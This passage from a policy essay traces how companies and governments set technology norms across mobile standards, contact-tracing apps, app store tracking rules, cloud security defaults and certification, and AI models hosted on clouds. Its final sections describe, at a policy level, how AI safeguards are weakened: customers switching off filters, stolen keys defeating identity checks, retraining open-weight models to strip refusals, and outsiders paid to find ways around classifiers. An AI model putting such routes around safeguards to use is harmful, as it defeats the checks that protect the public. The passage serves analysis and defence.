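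The United States achieved this without a network supplier to match Huawei. Bruer and Brake note that it relied on a patchwork of more specialised companies. Its influence came partly from security alliances and partly from its control over chip technology that Huawei's suppliers needed. That supports a version of the capability claim, although the decisive capability was in chip-making rather than mobile networks. Even so, many countries outside the US alliance system continued to buy from Huawei.

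Bans on Huawei equipment did not remove Huawei's work from the standard. An Australian network built by Ericsson still uses polar codes, and a phone maker may still owe Huawei royalties. 3GPP stayed together, although *Global Rivalry* reports that for a short period in 2019 the chairs of its meetings had to read out a statement about complying with American export rules.

### New IP and the limits of a friendly forum

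In 2019, Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and the Chinese industry ministry asked the ITU to begin work on New IP, a protocol that would change the technology underneath the internet. Huawei argued that the existing Internet Protocol (IP), which carries packets of data between networks, could not guarantee the timing or security that applications such as remote surgery and holographic calls would need.

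Critics saw New IP as a political design and feared it would build user tracking into the network and let a central authority disconnect devices. Supporters said they were solving technical problems and had no such aim. The proposal was too general to settle the dispute because it described its goals in more detail than how the protocol would work.

The choice of the ITU also caused concern. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains IP. It is an open group of engineers, who are expected to speak for themselves rather than for an employer, whereas governments have the main say in the ITU. *Global Rivalry* describes Western industry as favouring company-run bodies, while Chinese companies have found the ITU more useful, partly because African and Asian governments adopt its standards as regulation. China similarly prefers United Nations forums in its AI diplomacy.

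The ITU's study groups declined to take up Huawei's plan to replace IP. The IETF had told the ITU in 2020 that it saw no case for replacing the protocol, since engineers could extend it where applications needed more. The United States, Britain and several other European governments also opposed the plan. Its backers later reintroduced some of the ideas under other names.

Huawei supplied a large part of the world's network equipment, so it could have built New IP into its own products. But a network using it would still have needed to reach everyone on the old protocol. The installed base that favoured Huawei in telephone equipment hindered it here, and New IP did not offer enough improvement for operators and software developers to justify switching.

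## Smartphone platforms: contact tracing and app store rules

Apple alone decides how iOS works, and Google largely decides how Android does, whereas rival companies negotiate the specifications for mobile networks through 3GPP. According to Chatham House's study of Britain's contact-tracing app, these two operating systems have 99.75 percent of the global market. An operating system controls what every app can do with a phone's radio, camera and stored data, so either company can make a privacy practice a condition of reaching its users. In 2020, several European governments wanted contact-tracing apps that did not meet Apple's conditions.

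### How phones trace contacts

Health workers traditionally trace an infectious disease by asking patients whom they have met and warning those people. This was difficult with COVID-19 because patients could not name strangers they had sat beside on a bus. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) cited estimates that about half of all transmission happened before the infected person had symptoms, which left little time for interviews.

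A phone can help by using Bluetooth, its short-range radio, to broadcast a random number that changes every few minutes. Nearby phones store the numbers they receive, and judge distance roughly from the strength of the signal. Suppose Ana and Ben sit near each other on a bus and Ana later tests positive. There are two ways to warn Ben:

- In a decentralised system, Ana's phone uploads the numbers it *sent*. Every other phone downloads the list and compares it with the numbers it has stored. Ben's phone finds a match and warns him, and the server never learns that the two met.
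- In a centralised system, the server issues the numbers and knows which account each belongs to. Ana's phone uploads the numbers it *received*, including Ben's. The server looks up his account and works out whether he was close to her for long enough to be at risk.

Troncoso and colleagues, who designed the decentralised system DP-3T, objected that a central server could build up a map of who had met whom. Even if the accounts had no names, someone could often identify people by comparing the map with other records. An infected user could also trigger a false alarm by adding a victim's number to the upload. They acknowledged that, in their own design, a technically skilled user could find out when a matching contact had happened, and so perhaps guess who was infected, whereas a central server would hide the time.

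Public health experts thought a central server would show them where infections were clustering and let them adjust the definition of a risky contact as evidence came in. Troncoso and colleagues replied that the server's data could not reveal who had infected whom, and that officials should not combine an untested warning system with a research project.

Both designs need many users, because the app can detect an encounter only if both people run it. If 23 percent of a population uses the app and users mix evenly with everyone else, it can detect about 5 percent of encounters (0.23 × 0.23). At 4 percent, it can detect less than 0.2 percent.

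### Why the operating system favoured one design

A contact-tracing app works only if it can keep using Bluetooth while the phone is locked. According to MacRumors' *France Wants Apple to Lift iPhone Bluetooth Restrictions* (2020), iOS let an app that sent its data off the phone use Bluetooth only while the phone was unlocked and the app was open. Apple presented the restriction as a privacy protection, but it also meant that a centralised app would miss most contacts around an iPhone.

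On 10 April 2020 Apple and Google announced Exposure Notifications, a joint system that would handle Bluetooth inside the operating system, even on a locked phone, while public health agencies built apps on top (Apple 2020). DP-3T's designers had first published their proposal a week earlier. *Blind-sided by privacy* (Sharon 2020) noted that the companies' draft adopted many requirements that privacy experts had set out and drew on DP-3T. The practice therefore began with academics who had no phone platform, and two companies with billions of users put it into effect.

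Google (2020) set conditions in its terms of 4 May. Each country could normally have only one app, which a public health authority had to endorse. The app could not ask for the phone's location, require personal data before warning users, or help the police enforce quarantine. Google also barred apps from collecting the numbers that phones received from one another. A central server could not match contacts without those numbers, so an agency that accepted the terms in effect chose the decentralised design.

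### Germany, Britain and France

Until Friday 24 April, Germany supported PEPP-PT, a centralised system that would have needed Apple to change the iPhone's settings. On Sunday the chancellery and health ministers announced a "strongly decentralised" app instead. A senior government source told Reuters that Apple's refusal had left no alternative (Busvine and Rinke, 2020). But partners were already leaving PEPP-PT, and hundreds of scientists had signed an open letter warning that central storage could allow "unprecedented surveillance of society at large". Apple's refusal probably determined the timing, but German critics might have forced the change anyway.

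Britain tested both designs before choosing one. NHSX, the health service's digital unit, had been working on a centralised app since 7 March and began a trial on the Isle of Wight on 5 May. The next day it started work on a second version that met Apple and Google's conditions. On 15 June the unit's head, Matthew Gould, sent ministers the following results (Gould 2020, *NHS COVID 19 App*).

| Test | Britain's centralised app | Version using the Apple and Google system |
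|---|---|---|
| Contacts detected by iPhones | 4% | 99% |
| Contacts detected by Android phones | 69% | 99% |
| Distance | Average error of about 0.5 metres, in simulations with a new algorithm | No estimate of distance, only a score based on signal loss |
| Contacts lasting 12 to 13 minutes | Often recorded as too short | Usually recorded as 15 minutes |
| Expected release | Early July | Mid-August |

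Neither version was good enough to release. The British team had a better method of measuring distance, but it had repeatedly failed to make its app detect contacts reliably on iPhones. Gould advised ministers to switch because he thought the team was more likely to improve the other system's distance estimates than to solve the iPhone problem. The government announced the change on 18 June, after spending about £11.8 million on the first app. Health Secretary Matt Hancock blamed Apple for refusing to change its system, Buchan (2020) reported in *Coronavirus*.

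The new app reached England and Wales on 24 September. By late December it had about 13.5 million active users, 23 percent of the population, according to *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023). The paper estimates that the app's warnings prevented about 1 million infections (plausible range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and about 9,600 deaths in the first year. These estimates come from a model that assumes how much people changed their behaviour after a warning, and several of the researchers worked for the UK Health Security Agency or for Zühlke, the company that built the app. Even so, users who had recently received a warning were always at least twice as likely to test positive as users who had not, so the warnings did identify people at higher risk.

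France refused to switch. In April its digital minister, Cédric O, asked Apple to lift the Bluetooth restriction, and Apple declined. O told reporters that fighting the virus was "a matter for governments and not necessarily for big American companies", NDTV reported. France launched its centralised app, StopCovid, on 2 June. In its first weeks 68 users reported a positive test, and the app warned 14 people, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. By October it had just under 2.8 million downloads and had warned about 800 people, and President Macron admitted it had not worked.

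Low use limited StopCovid more than Apple's restriction did. iPhones had only about a fifth of the French market, and with 4 percent of the population using the app, almost no encounters involved two users. Health Minister Olivier Véran defended StopCovid by telling parliament that 4,900 patients had reported a positive test through it, compared with 3,700 through Germany's app, which 18 million people had downloaded (Assemblée nationale). These figures don't show how much the iPhone problem mattered, because they count patients who reported a test, while the problem affected how well phones recorded contacts.

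The government relaunched the app as TousAntiCovid on 22 October 2020, still with central matching, and over the following year added travel permits and the health pass that people needed to enter restaurants. Registrations reached 36.9 million by the end of November 2021, according to the Ministère des Solidarités et de la Santé's *Rapport d'activité TousAntiCovid* (2022), although users named the health pass rather than contact tracing as their main reason for installing it. By the time France ended Bluetooth tracing in January 2023, the app had warned more than 4.3 million people, according to the Direction générale de la santé's *Rapport d'activité TousAntiCovid* (2023). The English and Welsh app sent about 7 million warnings in its first year with far fewer installations, but the two apps used different definitions of a risky contact. France showed that a government could refuse the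 companies' terms and still run a large system, though with some loss of performance.

Germany's app had more than 48 million downloads before the government retired it in June 2023, according to the federal government's *Corona-Warn-App to go into hibernation mode*. By mid-July 2020, Sharon had listed a dozen places that had adopted or planned to adopt the Apple and Google system, including Canada, Japan and Malaysia.

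### Were Apple and Google right to insist?

Supporters argued that people would not use an app they distrusted. On the day of the announcement, Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, said people would trust such systems only if they were voluntary and kept data on the device (ACLU). The companies also said that an exception would set a precedent for governments that wanted to track their populations. That argument has some force, because if Apple had given Britain a feature, it could hardly have told a repressive government that the feature was impossible. Leaked advice suggesting that ministers might be able to identify users also weakened Britain's case.

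Chatham House's study argued that the central issue was legitimacy, because two unaccountable companies had withheld essential technology until an elected government accepted their policy. All the public health professionals interviewed for the study thought central data was essential for understanding the epidemic. The study also found it ironic that Google, which collects vast amounts of data centrally, denied a health service the same method.

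Sharon, a philosopher of technology, accepted that the companies' design might protect privacy, but objected that their expertise in making phones had given them unearned power over health policy. A debate confined to privacy, Sharon argued, would miss this. Ray (2021), in *Just Plain Dumb*, argued that the privacy limits were too strict, since people already shared more sensitive data with other apps every day.

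The companies overruled some democracies, but others shared their preference for a decentralised design. The European Parliament called for decentralised apps, the EU's data protection supervisor welcomed the companies' plan, and Switzerland, Austria and Estonia had backed DP-3T on their own initiative. Evidence from Kendall and colleagues suggests the design worked, although nobody knows whether a centralised app with full access to the iPhone would have saved more lives. Even if the companies chose the better design, the complaint about accountability still holds. A British voter who preferred the centralised app could vote against Hancock, but neither the voter nor Hancock had any formal way to challenge Apple's decision.

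The case favours the deployment claim over the capability claim. Britain had the better distance algorithm and a health service that knew what it needed, but Apple controlled the phones. Apple and Google also enforced the norm more strictly than most regulators could, because apps that ignored it did not work properly.

### App stores as safety regulators

In normal times the companies control apps through their stores. Under Apple's contract with developers, an app can reach the App Store only "if selected by Apple". Apple's reviewers and automated tools check each submission for malware, fraud and breaches of its guidelines. The operating system enforces a second set of rules by requiring installed apps to get the user's permission before they can access the phone's location, contacts or microphone. Google has similar rules for its Play store, but lets Android users install apps from elsewhere.

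In April 2021 Apple extended the permission system to advertising. Many free apps earn money from targeted advertising, which combines records of what people do in the app with data from other companies' apps and websites. On iPhones, companies relied on an advertising identifier, a code unique to each phone, to combine this data. Under App Tracking Transparency (ATT), an app must now show a prompt in Apple's wording before it tracks anyone this way. If the user refuses, iOS withholds the identifier. Apple also forbids developers to recognise the phone by other means, such as combining its model, settings and network address into a "fingerprint".

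About a year after the launch, the analytics company Flurry found that only roughly a quarter of users worldwide had agreed to tracking. Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022.

Developers complied less fully than those figures suggest. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 British iPhone apps from before and after the new rules. Apple had blocked the advertising identifier, but the apps contained about as many tracking tools as before, and many still collected enough information to fingerprint a phone. Nine apps broke Apple's rules by using code from a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba to generate a shared identifier. The study also found that Apple's definition of tracking left out much of the data that large companies, including Apple, collect through their own services.

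Apple could enforce the part of the norm that iOS controlled directly. For the rest, it relied on a contract and on reviewers who could not see what developers did with data on their own servers. Cheyre and colleagues (2023) found that developers did not abandon the iPhone. They used fewer advertising tools and more tools for payments and user accounts, which suggests that some changed how they made money instead of evading the rule.

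### How far can law take back a gatekeeper's rule?

European competition authorities accepted that users should be able to refuse tracking, but objected to how Apple had applied the rule. Mobile Dev Memo's *Apple forced to restructure ATT* quotes Germany's Bundeskartellamt as saying that other companies had to obtain consent twice, once under data protection law and again through Apple's prompt, while Apple's own services did not have to use the prompt. Apple also sells advertising, so its rule restricted its competitors more than itself.

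France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, and Italy fined it €98 million that December. Authorities in Poland, Portugal and Brazil have also opened cases, according to the German advertising industry association ZAW (2026). The French fine was less than Apple's average daily profit in 2024. The fine did not remove the prompt, and a Paris judge later declined to suspend ATT in France, as Apfelpatient reported.

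Germany went further by changing the rule itself. A 2021 law gives the Bundeskartellamt stronger powers over a few very large technology companies, and in March 2025 the country's highest civil court confirmed that Apple was one of them. In August 2026 the authority made commitments from Apple legally binding. According to PPC Land (2026), Apple must remove the warning hand symbol and the word "tracking" from the prompt. It must also give publishers up to 4,000 characters to explain why advertising pays for their apps, and offer them three ways to avoid asking for consent twice. The commitments last seven years and apply only to users in Germany, although other EU countries may follow (iClarified (2026)).

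Five years after Apple introduced the permission requirement, the German authority kept it but changed the wording of the question. Apple had made the original rule in one software update that covered every country where it sold phones. This difference in speed and reach is a large part of a gatekeeper's advantage over a regulator.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) tries to reduce the delay by setting obligations in advance for companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. Since March 2024 it has required Apple to let European iPhone users install apps from competing stores. It also requires gatekeepers to open certain phone features to other companies. In March 2025 the Commission ordered Apple to open several connectivity features to makers of watches, headphones and other devices, including one that lets their apps keep running in the background. If that duty had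 existed in 2020, France might have had a legal argument for the Bluetooth access it wanted, although Apple would have answered that the restriction protected privacy.

Even under the DMA, Apple keeps much of its role as a safety regulator. The Act permits strictly necessary and proportionate security measures, and Apple still checks every iPhone app for malware and serious defects, whichever store sells it. Rival stores can set their own rules on content and payment. Apple has generally limited the changes to the EU, where the law requires them, although Japan has since passed a similar law. European legislators have therefore created an exception to Apple's global rules, and other governments that want the same must pass their own laws.

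### Huawei without Google

A gatekeeper can also lose influence by shutting someone out. From May 2019, American export restrictions barred Google from supplying its apps and services for Huawei's new phones. Huawei could still build working phones with Android's open-source core, which anyone may use, but they lacked Google's app store, Maps and Gmail. Many apps also depended on Google's software for functions such as notifications.

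Huawei's customers in China lost little, because Google's services were already unavailable there. Its customers in Europe lost apps they used every day, and its sales there fell sharply. American chip restrictions also caused much of that fall, so it was not due to the loss of Google's services alone.

Huawei responded by building up its own app store, AppGallery, and operating system, HarmonyOS, which it put on phones from 2021. It kept some practices it had inherited. HarmonyOS asks users for permissions much as Android does, and in 2020 Huawei released Contact Shield, a contact-tracing tool for phones without Google's services that also matched contacts on the device.

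Early versions of Huawei's HarmonyOS could run Android apps, so developers didn't need to rewrite them. By early 2024 the system had about 17 percent of smartphone sales in China, slightly more than iOS, but only about 4 percent worldwide, according to the research firm Counterpoint. That October Huawei released a version that no longer ran Android apps. Developers who want to reach that version's users must now write a separate app and submit it to Huawei's reviewers, and neither Google nor the US government has any say over the rules those reviewers apply.

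## Cloud computing: security certificates and default settings

Cloud providers rent out computers, storage and software over the internet. Outside China, the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in technology and customers, so the capability and deployment claims predict the same winner. The cloud is still a useful case because its safety practices came from several sources. The providers chose the default settings, but accountants and standards bodies wrote the audits, and governments still disagree about whose law governs the data.

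### What the provider secures and what the customer must

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has less control over its customers' software than Apple has over iPhone apps. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS secures the buildings, the machines and the virtualisation layer (the software that lets several customers share one machine). The customer is responsible for the security of what runs on top, including its applications, its firewall settings and the operating system of any virtual machine it rents.

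How security work is divided between provider and customer depends on the type of service. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) distinguishes infrastructure such as virtual machines, platforms on which developers build applications, and finished applications such as office software. Customers must install security updates on a virtual machine they rent, whereas the provider of an email service handles updates and customers decide only which employees can read which mailboxes.

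This division also affects who takes the blame. If a customer publishes its own files by mistake, the provider can truthfully say that its systems worked as designed. Amazon was in this position for years with its storage service, S3.

### How Amazon changed a default

S3 opened in 2006 and keeps files in containers called buckets. By 2021 it held more than 100 trillion files, according to *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023). *Heads-Up*, a post on AWS's news blog, notes that buckets have always been private unless the owner opens them. But several overlapping kinds of rule controlled access, and many owners set them incorrectly. In June 2017 a security researcher found an open bucket in which Deep Root Analytics, a contractor to the Republican Party, had left personal information about 198 million American voters.

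*Stratosphere* (2023) measured the problem by collecting and guessing bucket names on Amazon's, Google's and Alibaba's clouds. It found 2.1 million buckets, including 173,000 whose files anyone could list. Some were open on purpose, because companies use buckets to host public websites. But about a tenth of the public buckets contained sensitive material such as backups, databases or cryptographic keys, and one held more than 8,000 of a travel agency's documents, including passports. Attackers look for such buckets. *Honeybuckets* set up decoys on S3, with names and contents chosen to attract intruders, and gathered strong evidence of how people exploit unsecured data.

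Amazon at first responded with advice and optional tools. In 2018 it added Block Public Access, a setting that overrides any rule that would open a bucket. *Stratosphere* found that the share of public Amazon buckets with dangerous permissions, such as letting strangers delete files, dipped in 2017 and 2018 but rose again within a year and further in 2020. Customers who do not know that a bucket is open have no reason to look for the setting that closes it, though other causes probably contributed to the rise, including an influx of less experienced customers.

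In December 2022 Amazon announced that it would turn on the setting that blocks public access for every new bucket. People who created buckets through its website already got the setting by default, but those who used programs did not. Amazon began the change on 5 April 2023 and had applied it in every region by 28 April (AWS, 2023). Owners who want a public bucket must now turn the setting off first. Microsoft made a similar change for storage accounts created after November 2023.

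Datadog, a company that sells monitoring and security software, compared storage settings across thousands of its customers in *State of Cloud Security* (2024).

| Share of storage among Datadog's customers | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon buckets with public access blocked | 73% | 79% |
| Amazon buckets open to the public | 1.5% | 1.48% |
| Microsoft containers open to the public | 5% | 2.6% |

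Use of Amazon's public-access block spread, but the share of open buckets hardly changed. The new default does not affect buckets created before April 2023, and some buckets are open on purpose. Microsoft's share of open containers nearly halved, although new private containers may have lowered it without anyone closing the old ones. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, by Datadog's Tafani-Dereeper, reports that use of these blocks was levelling off by 2025 and that leaks of medical and financial records were continuing.

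A weakness in Amazon's virtual machines gives clearer evidence of what defaults do. Each machine can get temporary credentials from a local service, and these give access to other parts of the customer's account. In 2019 an attacker used a badly configured firewall at the bank Capital One to fetch these credentials and copied data on about 100 million Americans. Amazon released a safer version of the service that November but kept the old one available. In September 2024, Datadog found that only 32 percent of its customers' machines required the safer version. The figure was 42 percent for machines launched in the previous two weeks and 10 percent for those more than a year old. Yet 70 percent of all machines had used only the safer version during those two weeks, so their owners could have required it without breaking anything.

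Microsoft and Google already enforced comparable protection by default. The company with the most customers therefore had the weaker setting, so more people inherited it.

A company's default settings can also apply in places where its home country's laws do not. Help Net Security's *Amazon S3 to apply security best practices for all new buckets* reported that the 2023 change to default settings would cover Amazon's Chinese regions, which local companies operate under Chinese law. Customers there received an American company's safety practice without any American authority over their data.

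### Audits as a condition of sale

Customers cannot inspect Amazon's data centres themselves, so they rely on auditors. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote SOC 2, under which an accounting firm examines a company's controls against published criteria. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and a company can add other categories, such as privacy or availability. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over several months. No law requires SOC 2, but many corporate buyers ask for a report before they sign a contract. A software company in Warsaw or Bangalore that wants to sell to an American bank will usually need one.

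ISO/IEC 27001 began in Britain. Government and industry wrote a code of practice in the early 1990s, and the British Standards Institution published it in 1995. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, turned the part that auditors certify into 27001 in 2005. A company must assess its risks, choose controls to match them and keep reviewing both, and an accredited certifier checks each year. 27001 also spread mainly through purchasing, since companies and governments in many countries ask their suppliers for the certificate. ISO and IEC have since published a comparable standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001.

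The US government runs its own scheme, FedRAMP. The White House budget office created it in December 2011 so that providers could sell a cloud service to many federal agencies after one security assessment, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. Providers adopt security controls from a government catalogue, more than 300 at the middle of three levels. An independent assessor tests the controls, and providers keep reporting weaknesses afterwards. Foreign companies selling cloud services to federal agencies must go through the same process. Defence contractors that keep sensitive information in an outside cloud must choose a provider that meets an equivalent standard. They must also pass this duty on to their subcontractors, including foreign ones, so FedRAMP affects some companies that never deal with Washington.

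The large providers' market share helped these practices spread. A small company that builds on AWS can give its auditor AWS's own report as evidence for the guards, locks and hardware, so it has to prove only the security of what it runs itself. But none of the three schemes began with a cloud provider, and ISO/IEC 27001 was published a year before Amazon launched S3. Amazon adopted the schemes because its customers asked for them.

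Other governments copied the method. In 2016 Germany's cybersecurity agency published C5, which uses auditors' reports much like those of SOC 2, and its French counterpart published SecNumCloud, which builds on ISO/IEC 27001.

Auditors have a reason to be lenient because the companies they examine pay them. A provider's certificate also covers only the provider's share of the security work. Amazon met all three standards in 2017, when Deep Root Analytics left its voter files publicly accessible on Amazon's servers.

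### Whose law governs the data

A certificate gives some assurance that a provider keeps intruders out, but it does not stop a government from ordering the provider to hand over data. In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails that it stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused, and an appeals court ruled in its favor in 2016. The Supreme Court was still considering the case in March 2018 when Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control wherever they store it. A provider can ask a court to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law, but the Act's procedure for this covers only countries that have signed an agreement with the United States.

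In July 2020, the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement that thousands of companies used to send personal data to the United States. The case arose from a complaint by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The court found that surveillance programmes run by American intelligence agencies went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge them in court. The ruling, known as Schrems II, left standard data-transfer contracts in place but required companies to check whether the law of the receiving country would let the recipient honour them.

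The ruling changed American practice somewhat. In 2022 President Biden ordered limits on surveillance and created a body to review Europeans' complaints, and in 2023 the European Commission approved a replacement for Privacy Shield. A lower EU court upheld the new arrangement in September 2025, and the challenger appealed.

The ruling did not send European customers to European providers. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) reports that European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there since. Three non-EU companies hold more than 70 percent. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French consent. He said he could not, but added that it had never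 happened.

### Europe's unfinished cloud certificate

European officials tried to deal with foreign legal control through certification. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has spent years developing EUCS, a certificate for cloud services that would be voluntary unless a law required it. ITPro's *EU lawmakers drop sovereignty requirements for cyber security labeling scheme* quotes an earlier draft under which "Certified cloud services are operated only by companies based in the EU". Foreign providers could have taken part only as minority partners in joint ventures. European banks, clearing houses and insurers objected that technical requirements should come before political ones, and the drafters removed the rule.

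Governments still could not agree on EUCS in June 2024, when the organisers of a meeting took a vote on it off the agenda, according to Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again*. One open question was whether member states could add their own criteria. France in particular had reason to care because it had revised SecNumCloud in 2022 to limit foreign ownership of certified providers. In January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the law behind EU certificates. The draft would require ENISA to finish new schemes within 12 months of a request, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). National schemes that overlap with an EU one would have to end, Agence Europe reported.

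In June 2026 the European Commission conceded that certificates can test technical security but are not suited to wider concerns about sovereignty. It moved those concerns into its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act and said that work on EUCS would resume. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, sets out four levels of assurance for cloud services that public bodies buy:

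- **Level 1** is the minimum for almost all of these services. Providers must keep infrastructure and customer data in the EU, and foreign-controlled ones must guarantee that they have no duty to report unexploited security flaws to a foreign government.
- **Level 2** also requires staff in the EU and an EU cloud security certificate. Foreign-controlled providers must prevent foreign access to customer data and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions.
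- **Level 3** requires EU ownership and control, unless the Commission has recognised the provider's home country. Among other conditions, that country must not be able to force providers to disrupt their services.
- **Level 4** allows no such exception and requires the provider to control all of its software components.

American companies could probably qualify at level 1, although Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud in Sensitive Government Work* (2026) claims that no American provider can legally meet these standards because of the CLOUD Act. Level 2 would be difficult because they would have to prevent the access that the CLOUD Act can compel. It also depends on a certificate that does not yet exist. Level 4 would be closed to them.

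National governments would decide which public services need which level, so the law's effect depends on how strict they are. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help a European alternative grow. The proposal would also make public buyers favour services with European technology, but Covington's analysis suggests this preference could count for at most 15 of 120 points in a tender. On 18 November 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service still listed the proposal as legislation in progress, and reported that some companies and groups, mostly from outside the EU, considered it discriminatory.

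European customers have thus inherited American security settings and accepted international audits with little controversy, while their governments have spent years contesting American legal power over the same services. American providers' large market share spread their security practices abroad but did not persuade buyers to accept American jurisdiction. It has still made that jurisdiction hard to escape, as European providers' flat market share suggests.

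### AI models on other companies' clouds

The large clouds also rent out access to AI models, including other developers' models. A customer's program sends text to a model on the cloud's machines and receives an answer, so the customer needs no AI hardware. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that more than one in five of the organisations it studied used such a service in September 2026. Among Amazon's customers, the share rose from 13 to 21 percent in a year.

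A host can forbid certain purposes in its usage policy, use automated systems to look for abuse, and run a filter, which is a separate program that checks each request and answer. Microsoft's standard filter covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and by default blocks anything it rates as medium or high severity. Amazon offers a similar set of filters, called Guardrails, but customers have to set them up.

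Identity checks are lighter. Customers need an account and a way to pay, and some models come with further conditions. Amazon, for example, asks new users of Anthropic's models to describe how they will use them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, but it had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later.

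With a closed model, customers have to follow the developer's rules as well as the host's, because the developer can withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the host does not need the developer's cooperation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step, under a licence that permits commercial use. Microsoft added R1 to its Azure cloud on 29 January, and Amazon followed the next day.

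That same week, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek's own app stored user data in China. A company that used R1 through Azure or Amazon sent nothing to DeepSeek. Its contract was with an American provider, which also held its data and would be the other party in any legal dispute. Microsoft applied its standard filter to R1 unless the customer turned it off. Amazon recommended Guardrails but let customers decide whether to use it.

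Brad Smith told the US Senate in May 2025 that Microsoft did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app, because of where the data went and the risk of propaganda, but that it had been able to change the model itself to remove harmful side effects. He did not say what Microsoft had changed. A few weeks earlier, Microsoft had published a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 that answered questions on political subjects the original avoided.

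These customers were subject to the host's rules instead of DeepSeek's policies and Chinese data law. The model kept its trained behavior, however, except where Microsoft or another company had retrained it. A host's filter therefore matters more for R1, whose updated version was easy to misuse in the American government tests described earlier, than for a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests.

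The protection a host adds depends on customers leaving it on. Filters can block legitimate work, so some customers have a reason to loosen them. Evidence about other settings suggests that most people leave defaults alone. Azure automatically creates permanent access keys for its AI services, although short-lived credentials are safer, and Datadog found that 97 percent of organisations kept this default. Criminals steal such keys and resell access to the models. This also defeats the host's identity checks, because the host sees only the legitimate customer's account.

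The safeguards weaken further as customers run more of the system themselves. If a customer installs R1 on a bare virtual machine rented from Amazon, Amazon's usage policy still forbids illegal uses, but its model filters run only if the customer adds them. Under the shared responsibility model, the customer is also responsible for the software on that machine. When someone runs R1 on their own computer, there is no host to see the requests, apply a filter or close the account, and the owner can retrain the model to remove any refusals DeepSeek trained into it.

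## Frontier safety frameworks: from company policy to law

Audits of cloud providers spread because corporate buyers asked for them. Buyers of AI have had less reason to ask whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, since the victims would mostly be other people. The main practice for dealing with that danger, the frontier safety framework, came from a small research organisation and the AI companies themselves. It is a published policy that sets out which abilities would make a developer's models dangerous, how the developer will test for them, and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them.

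Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by the end of 2025, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have made similar documents compulsory. The EU is a useful test of whether frontier capability or deployment ecosystems decide who sets AI norms, because European companies lead in neither models nor platforms.

### One threshold, from test to decision

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It borrowed the idea of biosafety levels, which set stricter precautions for laboratories that handle more dangerous germs. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the company's chief executive explained that a level 2 model carries risks comparable to those of other technologies. A level 3 model, he said, could let an unskilled person do things that would otherwise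 take, for example, a doctorate in virology.

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached CBRN-3, a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy such weapons.

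In one of the tests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* explains that the internet is the easiest alternative to reach, so a model is useful to an attacker only if it adds something to what a search would find.

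The participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Some outside specialists who tested whether the model would give dangerous help also told Anthropic that it behaved differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and applied the level 3 safeguards as a precaution. Its smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, had improved less and stayed at level 2.

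One of Level 3's two parts is a set of deployment safeguards that make it harder for customers to misuse the model. Separate AI models, called classifiers, scan each request and answer and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and exempts some vetted organisations whose legitimate work would otherwise trigger them.

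The security safeguards protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that would let a thief run it without any restrictions. Anthropic uses more than 100 controls, such as requiring two people to approve access. It has also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. Because the weights are large, this limit would slow a thief's copying and give the company a better chance of noticing.

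The tests are the weak point in this process. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether such evaluations show that a model could help an amateur make a weapon. A model might help someone write a plan but not produce a working pathogen, which is harder. Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged a version of this problem. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish.

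### From one company to twelve

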